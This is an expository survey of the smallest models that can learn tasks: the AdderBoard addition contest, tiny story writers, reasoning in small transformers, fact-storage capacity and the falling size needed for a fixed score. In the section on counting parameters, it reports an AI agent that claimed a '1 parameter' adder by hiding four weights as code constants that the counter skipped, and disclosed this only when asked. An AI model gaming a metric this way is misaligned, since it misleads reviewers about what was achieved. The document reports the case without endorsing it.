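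## How far the smallest trained model lies above the smallest possible one: ten-digit addition

If small models often fail because training can't find a circuit that would fit, the smallest model that learns a task should be larger than the smallest one that could do it with the right weights. Ten-digit addition is a good place to measure the difference, because some people train tiny transformers to do it from random weights, while others set the weights by hand. The smallest trained adder so far appears to have 57 parameters, and the smallest with hand-set weights has 5.

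### The AdderBoard challenge

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train as small a transformer as they could to add two ten-digit numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then turned the problem into an open contest, AdderBoard, which ranks models with trained weights separately from those with hand-set weights.

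To qualify, a model must give the exact sum for at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs that were not in its training data. The checking program also tests ten extreme cases, such as sums with the longest possible carries.

Several rules are meant to ensure that the weights do the addition, not the surrounding code. An entry needs at least one attention layer and must write the sum one digit at a time, adding each new digit to its input. The code may not loop over the digits or keep the carry in a separate variable. As a rule of thumb, someone should be able to load different weights and use the same code for another task. Contestants may choose the input format, such as reversed digits, as long as it is fixed and doesn't contain the answer.

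The count covers distinct parameters, so a matrix used in two places counts once. Position encodings count if they are learned, but not if they follow a fixed formula such as a sine function.

By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the board had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one had 10. Two papers report smaller models that are not on the board, one of each kind. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026; Claude is Anthropic's AI model) describes a trained model with 57 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-set model with 5, whose weights an AI research agent set in a single eight-minute run in October.

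| Parameters | Source of the weights | Accuracy | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | Training | 100% | Two layers of width 16 |
| 1,644 | Training | 99.04% | Reads the digits in pairs |
| 777 | Training | 99.69% | One layer of width 7 |
| 311 | Training | 99.999% | One layer of width 4, with compressed matrices |
| 62 | Training | 100% | One layer of width 3, with many shared weights |
| 57 | Training | 100% | One layer of width 5, with one matrix doing three jobs |
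| 36 | Set by hand | 100% | Two layers that hold the whole sum as one number |
| 10 | Set by hand | 100% | One layer of width 2 |
| 5 | Set by hand | 100% | One layer with two heads |

### How five numbers can add

An adder has to match up digits with the same place value, add each pair and pass on any carry. The five-parameter model does this with the digits in reverse order, units first. As *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) explains, each output digit then depends on only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. With the normal order, accuracy in that study levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples.

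Given 37 + 25, a two-digit version of the model would read each number backwards with a 0 after it (730 and 520), then write 2, 6 and 0, which is 062 in reverse.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Place | units | tens | hundreds | units | tens | hundreds | units | tens | hundreds |

With two-digit numbers, digits with the same place value are always three positions apart. If the position encoding repeats every three positions, digits with the same place value get the same code, and an attention head can find them whatever the digits are. With ten-digit numbers, the encoding repeats every 11 positions.

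Suppose the model has just written the 2 at position 7. One head attends to the tens digits, 3 and 2, and averages them. The other head attends to the units digits (7, 5 and the 2 just written) and combines them into (*s* − *o*)/3, where *s* is the sum of the two input digits and *o* is the output digit.

The carry can be read from this value. If the units produced no carry, *o* is equal to *s*, or to *s* + 1 if a carry came in from below, so *s* − *o* is 0 or −1. If they did produce a carry, *o* is ten lower and *s* − *o* is 10 or 9. Here it is 12 − 2 = 10, so the tens need an extra 1. A steep threshold halfway between 0 and 9 turns the difference into a carry *c* of 0 or 1. The model then scores each candidate digit *k* with

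$$\text{logit}(k)=\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{10}\,(a+b+c-k)\right)$$

where *a* and *b* are the two digits to add. The cosine is highest when *k* equals the total or differs from it by ten, so 7 + 5 gives 2 without any further step.

The five parameters are the angle 2π/10, the sharpness of the attention, the steepness and position of the carry threshold, and a factor of 2 that turns the average of two digits back into their sum. A carry can travel through any number of places because each digit the model writes already includes the carry that came in. The output serves as memory, much like the written steps that let a one-layer model follow a long journey.

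The 36-parameter model works differently. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, it writes the highest digit first, so it has to account for every carry before it starts. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from each digit to the next, which lets it combine both numbers into one total. For 37 + 25, the total is 62, or 6.2 tens. The model picks the digit *k* for which *k* + 0.5 is closest to 6.2, which is 6, then subtracts 60 and moves on to the units. As with the Markov chains, the circuit can be this small only because its numbers are so precise. Holding an 11-digit total in a single number takes double precision, because 32-bit numbers keep only about seven decimal digits.

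### What training found with 57 parameters

In the model that Zarechnev and Claude trained, the vector at each position has two numbers for the digit and three for its place. The ten digits are points on an arc of a circle, about 7.7° apart, so a radius, a starting angle and a step size define the whole embedding table. The attention scores use only the three place numbers. Queries and keys share one matrix, which alone would make attention symmetric, so the model also learns an angle for rotating the queries.

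*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to a slightly larger version, shows how the model adds. The rotation makes the head attend one place ahead, to the two digits to be added next. Each gets about half the attention, so the head's output corresponds to the midpoint between their points on the arc. The direction of this midpoint depends only on the digits' sum. For example, the midpoint between 3 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 6 both lie in the same direction as the point for 4. Two hidden units in the MLP then detect whether the sum is at least ten. When Zarechnev and Claude tried a single unit, only 60% of the output tokens were correct.

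| Part of the 57-parameter model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Arc of digits | 3 |
| Learned positions for the equals sign and the last output digit | 6 |
| Query and key matrix, with the rotation angle | 13 |
| Attention output | 10 |
| First layer of the MLP | 10 |
| One matrix for the values, the second layer of the MLP and the final scores | 10 |
| Normalisation | 5 |

It is less clear how the model handles a carry that started several places below. A one-layer model's earlier outputs are available when it writes the next digit, and the five-parameter model relies on them. Zarechnev and Claude first write that a one-layer model can't pass carries through its earlier outputs and has to work the carries out from the input digits. But later in the same paper, they report that the 57-parameter model does pass them this way, and that it began doing so when they forced it to reuse weights.

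*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines larger adders. Of 46 small models trained on numbers of up to 13 digits, 29 were right more than 99.99% of the time. All of the accurate models shared the same basic circuit, but they differed in which heads did which job and how much spare machinery they had. They work from left to right, gradually narrowing down which carries are possible. The five-parameter model uses a different algorithm, so the circuit depends on the order in which the model writes the digits as well as on the task.

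Zarechnev and Claude reduced a 242-parameter model to 57 parameters in twelve steps. At each step they looked for weights in the trained model that were close to zero, close to each other or serving similar functions. For example, one row of the query and key matrix had shrunk to almost zero, so they removed it.

They couldn't plan these steps in advance, because restrictions that failed at one size worked at another. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the model gave 61.5% accuracy at width 6 and 100% at width 5. Compressing the attention output gave 0.08% at one size and 100% at another. The largest saving, 37 parameters, came from a step that replaced two heads of three numbers each with one head of five. Baherwani and colleagues found that extra heads make attention patterns easier to find, but that a head must first be wide enough for its task. Three numbers may be too few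 here, so this step doesn't necessarily contradict their finding.

### More practice on long carries

A carry passes through any place where the two input digits add up to nine, as in 9,999 + 1. Two random digits have a one in ten chance of adding up to nine, so each extra place a carry passes through makes it ten times rarer. Random training sums therefore hardly ever include the longest carries, which are the hardest cases.

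Zarechnev and Claude therefore filled 80% of the early training with carry-heavy sums. For the 57-parameter model, they reduced this share steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000 of a 60,000-step run, which takes about five minutes on one GPU.

With an earlier recipe, about one seed in ten succeeded at 75 parameters. That recipe used a 30% share of carry-heavy sums and removed them whenever single-token accuracy passed 90%. With a higher share, accuracy fell as soon as the sums were removed, which brought them back, and the cycle repeated. At 74 parameters, with the 80% share and the steady reduction, all three seeds tested succeeded.

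If the true success rate were still 10%, three successes out of three would happen one time in a thousand, so the improvement is very probably real. But a 40% rate would give the same result about 6% of the time, so Zarechnev and Claude's figure of "100% of seeds" is far from certain. They also changed the share and the schedule together, so we can't tell which mattered more. For the 57-parameter model, they list one seed that works and give no success rate.

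Still, the comparison supports the idea that most of the earlier runs failed because training did not find a solution, rather than because the models were too small. The two versions differ by one parameter, which was redundant because the 75-parameter model had already learned two nearly equal values for it. As in the seed experiments on addition, a model can be large enough even if most training runs at its size fail.

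Learning also looks more sudden than it is. In the 67-parameter version, accuracy on single tokens rose slowly, while the share of completely correct sums jumped from 0% to 100% at around step 46,000. If errors were independent, a model that got 70% of digits right would get only 2% of 11-digit sums right.

### The cliff at 800 parameters

Early in the contest, several people independently saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, and multiple teams settled on a width of 7 as the best choice. Claude Code had reported a similar transition at width 16 in its original 6,080-parameter run. The current record for a trained adder is 14 times smaller than 800 parameters, so the early drop in accuracy did not mark the minimum size.

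The first big reduction came from storing each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A matrix that turns 7 numbers into 14 has 98 weights. Reducing the 7 numbers to 3 and then expanding those to 14 takes two matrices with 21 + 42 = 63 weights. This method, combined with weight sharing in some entries, took the record from 777 parameters to 311. Later contestants shared more weights between parts of the model and represented the digits as points on an arc instead of storing them in a table.

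None of this changed the task or the accuracy required. The 800-parameter cliff was real for the designs and training methods that people had tried by then, but it set only an upper bound on the size of the smallest trainable model. The 57-parameter result should also be read as an upper bound, especially since Zarechnev and Claude list several more ways to try to cut parameters, such as training a smaller model to match the 57-parameter model's outputs.

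### What a score of 99% allows

A model can pass the test without learning to add every pair of numbers. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu considers a design that replaces attention with a weighted sum over three neighbouring places. With weights in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1, the design handles carries that start one or two places below, but not those that start further down. Liu expects it to be 99.5% accurate.

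That figure fits a single digit better than a whole answer. A digit comes out wrong when the digits in each of the two places below it sum to nine and a carry arrives from further down. This has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. Eight digits of the answer can go wrong this way, so about 4% of sums would be wrong and the design would fail AdderBoard's test. A design that summed over four places would pass, with about 99.7% accuracy, even though it could not carry through three consecutive places that each sum to nine.

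Most of the leading entries get every test sum right, but random pairs are a weak test of long carries. Among 10,000 random pairs, we would expect about three with a carry that passes straight through four places, and probably none with one that passes through five. For longer carries, the test relies mainly on the ten extreme cases.

### The size of the gap

Zarechnev and Claude estimated that a trained model needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-set one. They compared their 57-parameter trained model with hand-set models of 36 to 40 parameters and divided by 40. The same trained model is 5.7 times as large as the best hand-set entry on AdderBoard, which has 10 parameters, and 11.4 times as large as the agent's 5-parameter model, a ratio eight times their estimate.

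The ratio could move again in either direction. Nobody has proved that a smaller model of either kind is impossible, so 57 is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest trained model, and 5 is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest possible one. Their ratio is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ratio.

The two models also have different architectures. The five-parameter model has a purpose-built carry gate, while the 57-parameter model has to learn a carry detector in a very small but ordinary MLP. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan doesn't report any attempt to train the five weights from random values. AdderBoard accepts any general-purpose training method, including evolutionary search, and one might well succeed with only five numbers to find. If it did, the measured gap would disappear, but only because the designer had already built most of the circuit into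 the architecture.

Comparing hand-set and trained weights within one design is more informative. Liu estimates that roughly 10 parameters should be enough for the three-place design in theory, but the version that learned the task had 181. Weights in a ratio of 100:10:1 are difficult to learn, and some hidden units can get stuck at zero early in training, so the model needs spare units. The trained model still ended up with weights in roughly that ratio.

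The builder of the 36-parameter model doubts that training could find it, because its scores are so large that training would almost certainly be unstable, and because hardly anyone trains in double precision. Zarechnev and Claude give similar reasons for the extra parameters in their model, including normalisation weights that a hand-set model can do without and softer carry thresholds that take more capacity to approximate. These explanations are plausible and suggest a real gap for most designs, but they don't establish its size.

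### What counts as a parameter

Parameter counts for the hand-set models depend heavily on the counting rules. By its builder's count, the 36-parameter model has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight is included, and 36 if identity matrices, which copy their input, are left out. The builder also gives lower totals for essentially the same approach. Reusing part of the digit embedding brings the total to 28, switching some heads to another standard position encoding would bring it to about 22, and leaving out the embeddings as well would bring it to about 12. *TinyAdder*, the published code, also includes a 9-parameter version, with a note that it is "pushing the rules".

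After one AI agent had reached 5 parameters, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan ran another session, in which an agent produced a model with "1 parameter" within two and a half minutes. It had turned four of the five weights into constants in the program, which the parameter counter did not include. The agent mentioned this when asked about risks for reviewers, and a stricter counter gave a total of 5.

Even the stricter count leaves out much of what makes the five-parameter model work. It excludes the position encoding because that is a fixed sine wave, but the wave's period of 11 lines up the digits. It also excludes the choice of which place each head attends to and the formula for the carry gate. Someone had to choose all of these for this task, just as they chose the five weights.

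*About the Addition Competition* sets out stricter rules for a rival contest run by Paradigm, an investment firm. Frozen parameters and most other stored numbers count, though shared weights still count only once. The 57-parameter model has ten fixed values for its positions, eight of them zero. If it stored all ten as frozen parameters, it would have 67 parameters under these rules. The listed checks don't mention constants written directly into the code, which is where the agent hid its weights.

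Sharing weights makes a larger difference. The 57-parameter model uses one matrix for three jobs, another for both queries and keys, and one set of normalisation weights in three places. Counting each use separately would give 99 parameters. The usual formula of 12 × depth × width² gives a much higher count, 300 for one layer of width 5, mainly because an ordinary MLP would have 20 hidden units and this model's has two.

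The progress in training holds under any of these choices. Even at 99 parameters plus the ten fixed values, the model is less than a fiftieth the size of the one Claude Code first produced. The counts also rank models fairly when they follow the same rules, and a trained entry proves that a model of that design and size can learn the task.

The hand-set record is harder to interpret because a designer can keep moving parts of the algorithm from the weights into the architecture. The minimum number of parameters for addition is undefined until the rules fix what the architecture may contain. The lower bound for one-layer induction avoids this problem because it limits how much information the heads can carry instead of counting weights. Nobody has yet proved a comparable limit for the AdderBoard models. Their parameter count is the same for five 64-bit numbers, which hold 320 bits, as for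 five numbers that are each 0 or 1.

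## How small a language model can be and still write, reason and recall facts

The five-parameter adder's weights were set by hand, but nobody knows how to do that for writing stories or for most other things language models do. Researchers therefore train small models and see which ones succeed. The smallest size that works depends heavily on the training data. Besides grammar, a model trained on the whole web has to use parameters for chemistry, football and computer code, which a model trained only on children's stories doesn't need to learn.

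### Writing simple stories

In early 2023, models with around 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too hard for models this small or whether their training text covered too much. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Without further instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write much the same story each time, so each prompt included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, along with features such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

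Eldan and Li trained models from scratch on these stories, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and 1 to 12 layers. They gave each model the beginnings of about 50 new stories, sampled ten completions of each, and had GPT-4 score them out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning. They trained other models to write stories that followed instructions, such as including certain words, and GPT-4 scored how well the stories did so.

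| Model | 12 × depth × width² | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 4 layers | 0.2 million | 5.31 | 3.77 | 3.97 | 3.79 |
| Width 64, 12 layers | 0.6 million | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 | 4.34 |
| Width 128, 2 layers | 0.4 million | 6.43 | 4.75 | 4.90 | 5.23 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 2.4 million | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 | 6.94 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.1 million | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 | 5.81 |
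| Width 768, 2 layers | 14.2 million | 8.01 | 8.42 | 6.68 | 7.97 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 56.6 million | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 | 8.36 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 | – |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 | 9.31 |

As model size increased, grammar improved first and creativity last. A two-layer model of width 128 matched GPT-2 large in grammar but was well behind it in consistency. Even the largest models, with about 80 million parameters, were clearly below GPT-4 in creativity.

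In Eldan and Li's results, the consistency score at width 64 rises from 2.41 with 2 layers to 4.75 with 12. At width 128, it rises from 4.75 to 7.20 over the same depths. They conclude that consistency emerges when the width goes from 64 to 128, but the improvement looks gradual, and the minimum size for consistent stories depends on what score counts as consistent.

Depth seems to help a model follow instructions and keep track of a story, while width seems to help it recall facts. The one-layer model of width 768 has three times as many layer weights as the 12-layer model of width 128. Its grammar and consistency are about the same, but it follows instructions much less well, and adding a second layer fixes most of this. On a separate set of prompts, the one-layer model recalled some everyday facts but failed every test of keeping track of the story. The models of width 64 recalled none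 of the facts but sometimes kept track. One layer can't form an ordinary induction head, which may partly explain the one-layer model's failures, since stories repeat names and objects.

In one prompt, which also needs a little reasoning, Lily likes cats and dogs but her mother refuses her a dog, and the model has to continue the story. A four-layer model with 33 million parameters had Lily ask "her dad for a cat", while a one-layer model with 21 million parameters had her ask "her mom again".

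The comparison with GPT-2 favours the small models because the test uses the kind of story they trained on. GPT-4 also helped write the training stories and graded the results, so it may have given higher marks to stories like its own. Still, these models write several paragraphs of coherent, simple English with fewer than 10 million parameters, including embeddings. The experiment does not show how small a model can be and still write ordinary English.

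### What later work on small writers has found

Follow-up studies mostly confirm how much the data matter. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), which takes the approach beyond English, describes earlier work on Arabic in which models trained on translated stories had quality problems. Further training on a small amount of good synthetic Arabic, about 1%, improved them significantly. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a teacher model scored stories written by small student models. Students with more pretraining scored higher both before and after further training on the teacher's scores, and the student with the least pretraining stayed near zero throughout.

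The stories in TinyStories may also be too easy. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) introduces a dataset with more varied grammar and recommends it over TinyStories for training and analysing small models. A model may therefore need to be larger to look fluent on the newer dataset than on the older one. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues used clean synthetic text to train larger models, of around a billion parameters. They trained these models for common-sense reasoning, after an earlier model had done well at Python.

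OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 contest to build the best model of ordinary web text within a fixed size limit. The weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, training could take at most ten minutes on eight GPUs, and the score was the loss on unseen web pages. The baseline needed 1.22 bits to encode each byte of text, and the best entry on a separate track for experimental designs needed 1.12.

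One entry blended each token's embedding with that of the token before it, much like the smeared keys that let a single layer do induction. Others fit in more parameters by storing each one in fewer bits, since 16 megabytes holds 16 million weights at 8 bits each but 32 million at 4 bits. The contest gives a good idea of what a model can do with a fixed amount of storage, but a loss of 1.12 bits doesn't show whether the model can write a coherent story.

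### Reasoning in written steps

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often did worse than when they answered directly. But those models had only seen a few worked examples in the prompt and had not been trained to reason in steps.

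Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, did train for it, with models of about 1 million parameters. These had 4 layers, a width of 128 and 16 heads per layer. A model this small has no hope of reasoning in English, so the inputs were strings of nested brackets, such as this one:

`(([{}()]){()[][]})`

The first task is to list the opening brackets on the way down to the most deeply nested pair. Here `{}` and `()` tie for deepest, and the rule is to choose the one on the right, so the answer is `(([(`. The second task is to find the largest group of side-by-side pairs that are all empty. Here that is `()[][]`, so the answer is `([[`.

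Some models learned to answer immediately, while others learned to first copy out the string repeatedly, each time leaving out a part that can't belong to the answer. On the first task, these models drop the shallowest empty pair at each step until a single chain is left, which takes five steps in the example.

The test strings had 32 pairs of brackets. Valle and Reid trained the models without certain depths (for the first task) or group sizes (for the second), then tested them on those. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten seeds.

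| Values left out of training | Task 1, at once | Task 1, with steps | Task 2, at once | Task 2, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 97.8 |
| Blocks | 94.6 | 98.7 | 76.9 | 97.3 |
| Even | 98.5 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

Written steps clearly help 1-million-parameter models when the missing values lie between values in the training data. They also help with values above the training range, though the models still fail about a third of the time. With the lowest values, the steps hurt performance in the first task and make little difference in the second. Strings with low values need far more steps than any in training, so the models apparently have not learned a procedure they can keep repeating.

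They don't always depend on their own steps either. On the lowest values, about 60% of the right answers in the first task and two thirds in the second came after steps that contained an error. (The scoring is strict, since a step counts as wrong unless it matches the reference exactly, so some of these errors may be harmless.)

Extra tokens also give a model more computation, which could help regardless of what the tokens contain. To check this, Valle and Reid trained models with dots in place of the steps. On the first task with random values left out, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 9.8%, so extra computation can't explain the benefit of the steps. But models that answered at once scored 93.6%, so the dots themselves must have lowered accuracy, and the drop overstates how much the content of the steps contributes.

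One million parameters is not a minimum for this kind of reasoning. Valle and Reid varied the size of the models that answer at once and found a fairly sharp boundary between sizes that could learn strings of a given length and sizes that couldn't. They also report that, near the limit of a model's capacity, the seed sometimes determined whether a run failed completely or succeeded perfectly, as in the experiments on long addition.

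General models that reason in ordinary language have also become much smaller. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that can answer with or without written reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored about 55% without reasoning and about 78% with it. The model is more than a hundred times smaller than those that seemed necessary in 2022, and a still smaller one might be enough. The reduction is largely due to training, since the small Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones.

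### Judging expressions longer than any in training

Another ability is applying a rule to inputs longer than any in the training data. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) reports a striking jump in this ability. The task is to decide whether a string such as id + id × id, where "id" stands for any variable, is a legal arithmetic expression. Any brackets must match. The training strings had at most 12 tokens.

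| Layers | Width | Parameters | Up to 12 tokens | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9,121 | 100% | near chance | near chance |
| 2 | 16 | 23,057 | 100% | near chance | near chance |
| 2 | 32 | 58,401 | 100% | near chance | near chance |
| 2 | 64 | 165,953 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Four models are too few to establish the phase transition that Wei describes between 58,000 and 166,000 parameters. The appendix that reports them doesn't give the number of seeds, so there may be just one run per size. If a quarter of runs succeeded regardless of size, three failures followed by a success would still happen about one time in ten. Even if the jump is real, the threshold could lie anywhere between those two sizes, which differ nearly threefold, and a different training set or a longer run could move it.

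This size threshold isn't really a threshold for matching brackets either, because the long legal expressions in the test had no nested brackets. The largest transformer got all of these right at 1,000 tokens but scored 0% on the five-token expression ((id)). Checking that variables and operators alternate would be mostly enough for expressions without nesting. When Wei added more deeply nested examples to the training data, a model of the same size handled brackets nested up to seven deep, but its accuracy on long expressions fell to between 75% and 82%.

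Wei's main subject, a neural cellular automaton, also succeeded, with far fewer parameters than the transformer. It is a grid of cells that repeatedly update themselves from their neighbours. With 18,658 parameters, it did well on strings of 500 tokens with all ten seeds and made no errors with nine of them. A single run with 1,210 parameters also made no errors at that length. The transformer result is therefore best read as a threshold observed for one design and one training recipe.

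### From a number of facts to a number of parameters

The size a model needs to recall facts can be estimated more firmly, because information takes up space. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. Since the values are random, a model can't work them out and has to store them. They used the probabilities a trained model gives to the right names and values to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

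Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter at their best when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Depth and width had little effect, and no model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Consider a model that has to know one million of these people. There are 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so each person takes

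$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The model also has to store which million of the 160 million possible names are on the list. This adds about log₂ 160, or 7.3, bits per person and brings the total to roughly 55 million bits.

If each parameter is a 16-bit number, a model with *P* parameters has at most 2 to the power 16*P* different settings. As with Alice's messages, there must be at least one setting for each possible list, so no model with fewer than 55/16, or about 3.4 million, parameters can learn every such list, however it is trained. (A designer who knew the list in advance could hide it in the program, as with the AdderBoard constants, so the bound applies only when the list is random.)

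The minimum for a trained model is higher. The most that any model stored was 2.3 bits per parameter, and at that rate the list needs 24 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models given up to 1.8 bits of information per parameter learned nearly all of it, so about 31 million parameters should be enough.

All of this assumes ideal training data. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 appearances per fact, this cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. If capacity grows in proportion to size in all these cases, the same million people need very different models:

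| Training data | Bits per parameter | Parameters for one million people |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact 1,000 times, no junk | 2 | 27 million |
| Each fact 100 times, no junk | 1 | 55 million |
| Each fact 100 times, with junk | 0.05 | 1.1 billion |
| Each fact 100 times, with junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 110 million |

The architecture matters much less. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, removing every MLP left the capacity about the same, so attention layers can store facts too. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

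### Why the estimates of storage differ

Studies have produced quite different estimates of how much a language model can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens and measured how far each model could compress them. A string of ten tokens, each drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities, contains 100 bits. If the string can be encoded in 30 bits using the trained model's probabilities, the model holds the other 70. Morris and colleagues added up these savings and used more and more strings until the total stopped growing.

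Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter across 16 model shapes.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on models that had to memorise random labels and found that they stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. The list of a million people would need 15 million parameters at the highest of the three rates, 27 million at 2 bits per parameter, and 70 million at 0.78.

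Much of the spread probably comes from what the models had to learn. In a random string, every token is new information and counts towards the total. In a biography, the model must also learn the wording of the sentences, which doesn't count, and link each value to a name so that it can recall the value when asked. With random labels, each example contributes only its label, but the model still has to tell the examples apart. The studies also used different models and training, so we can't say how much each factor contributes.

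All three figures measure what models achieved through training, which may be less than the architecture could hold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* makes this point about its own measurements. A minimum size calculated from any of these figures is therefore an estimate of the smallest model that can learn a task through training, which may be larger than the smallest that could do it in principle.

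How small a model can be also depends on which parameters are counted. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent each person as a single token with its own embedding. They proved that the embedding can store the answers to every question about that person, while a small MLP selects the answer to the question in the prompt. The number of attention and MLP weights then barely has to grow with the number of people. Models learned such solutions in training, and a frozen MLP worked on a completely new set of facts once the embeddings were replaced.

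The total number of parameters is about the same as in other designs, because each new person needs a new embedding vector. Researchers often leave embeddings out of the count for good reasons, but doing so here could make a tiny model appear to store an almost unlimited number of facts.

Recalling a chain of facts takes a larger model than recalling a single fact. To name the mother of someone's wife in one pass, a model can look up each link in turn, which requires an MLP whose width grows with the total number of facts. Alternatively, it can store the answer to every possible chain in each person's embedding, which means 1,000 answers per person for ten relations and chains of three. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model can't avoid roughly this trade-off unless it writes out intermediate steps. If it does, one layer and a modest embedding are enough for chains of any length.

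### Forecasting where an ability will appear

Most abilities can't be measured in bits, so the model size they require can't be calculated by division, but tests on small models can help predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that models too weak to do a task from a few examples in the prompt can do it after further training on that task. The more training examples they used, the weaker the model that could succeed. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to almost no examples to predict how capable models without this training must be before they start to succeed.

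The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of grade-school maths problems, where larger models had already succeeded. In some cases, results from small models alone correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance. The forecast is for one training recipe, and if parameters and training text grow together, four times the computation means only about twice the parameters.

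### The falling size needed for a fixed score

Training recipes keep improving, and a minimum size for a given score soon goes out of date. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They trained a series of reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match another model's score. Dividing this effective size by the other model's actual size gives its capability density:

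$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{size of the reference model with the same score}}{\text{actual size}}$$

A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out about four months after Mistral-7B and matched it with 35% of the parameters.

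The version of the "Densing Law" paper published in November 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the doubling time for capability per parameter is now about 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a fixed score would fall by a factor of about 170 over those 26 months.

A number like that calls for caution. The reference models for the 2024 version had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation. The effective size also assumes a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Developers now often train small models on many times more text, which raises their density even if nothing else about how they are made has improved. The scores came from five popular benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, which developers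 try hard to do well on.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a more modest example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks. That is a tenfold reduction in about three years, or a halving every 11 months, which is still enough to make any minimum size for reasoning estimated in 2023 badly out of date.

Knowledge of obscure facts doesn't seem to follow the same trend. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and used them to test open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. If the densing law applied to these questions, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, they rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval: −0.04 to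 0.33).

Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes the scores follow size more closely than they otherwise would. This filtering doesn't obviously explain why newer models do no better than older ones of the same size. That result is a little surprising, given how much Allen-Zhu and Li gained from cleaner data. Perhaps developers have used cleaner data mainly to improve reasoning and code.

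The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or only those active for any one token. Total parameters predicted these models' scores on the questions better than active parameters did, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. We would expect this if a fact takes up space in the model whether or not the model uses it for the current token.
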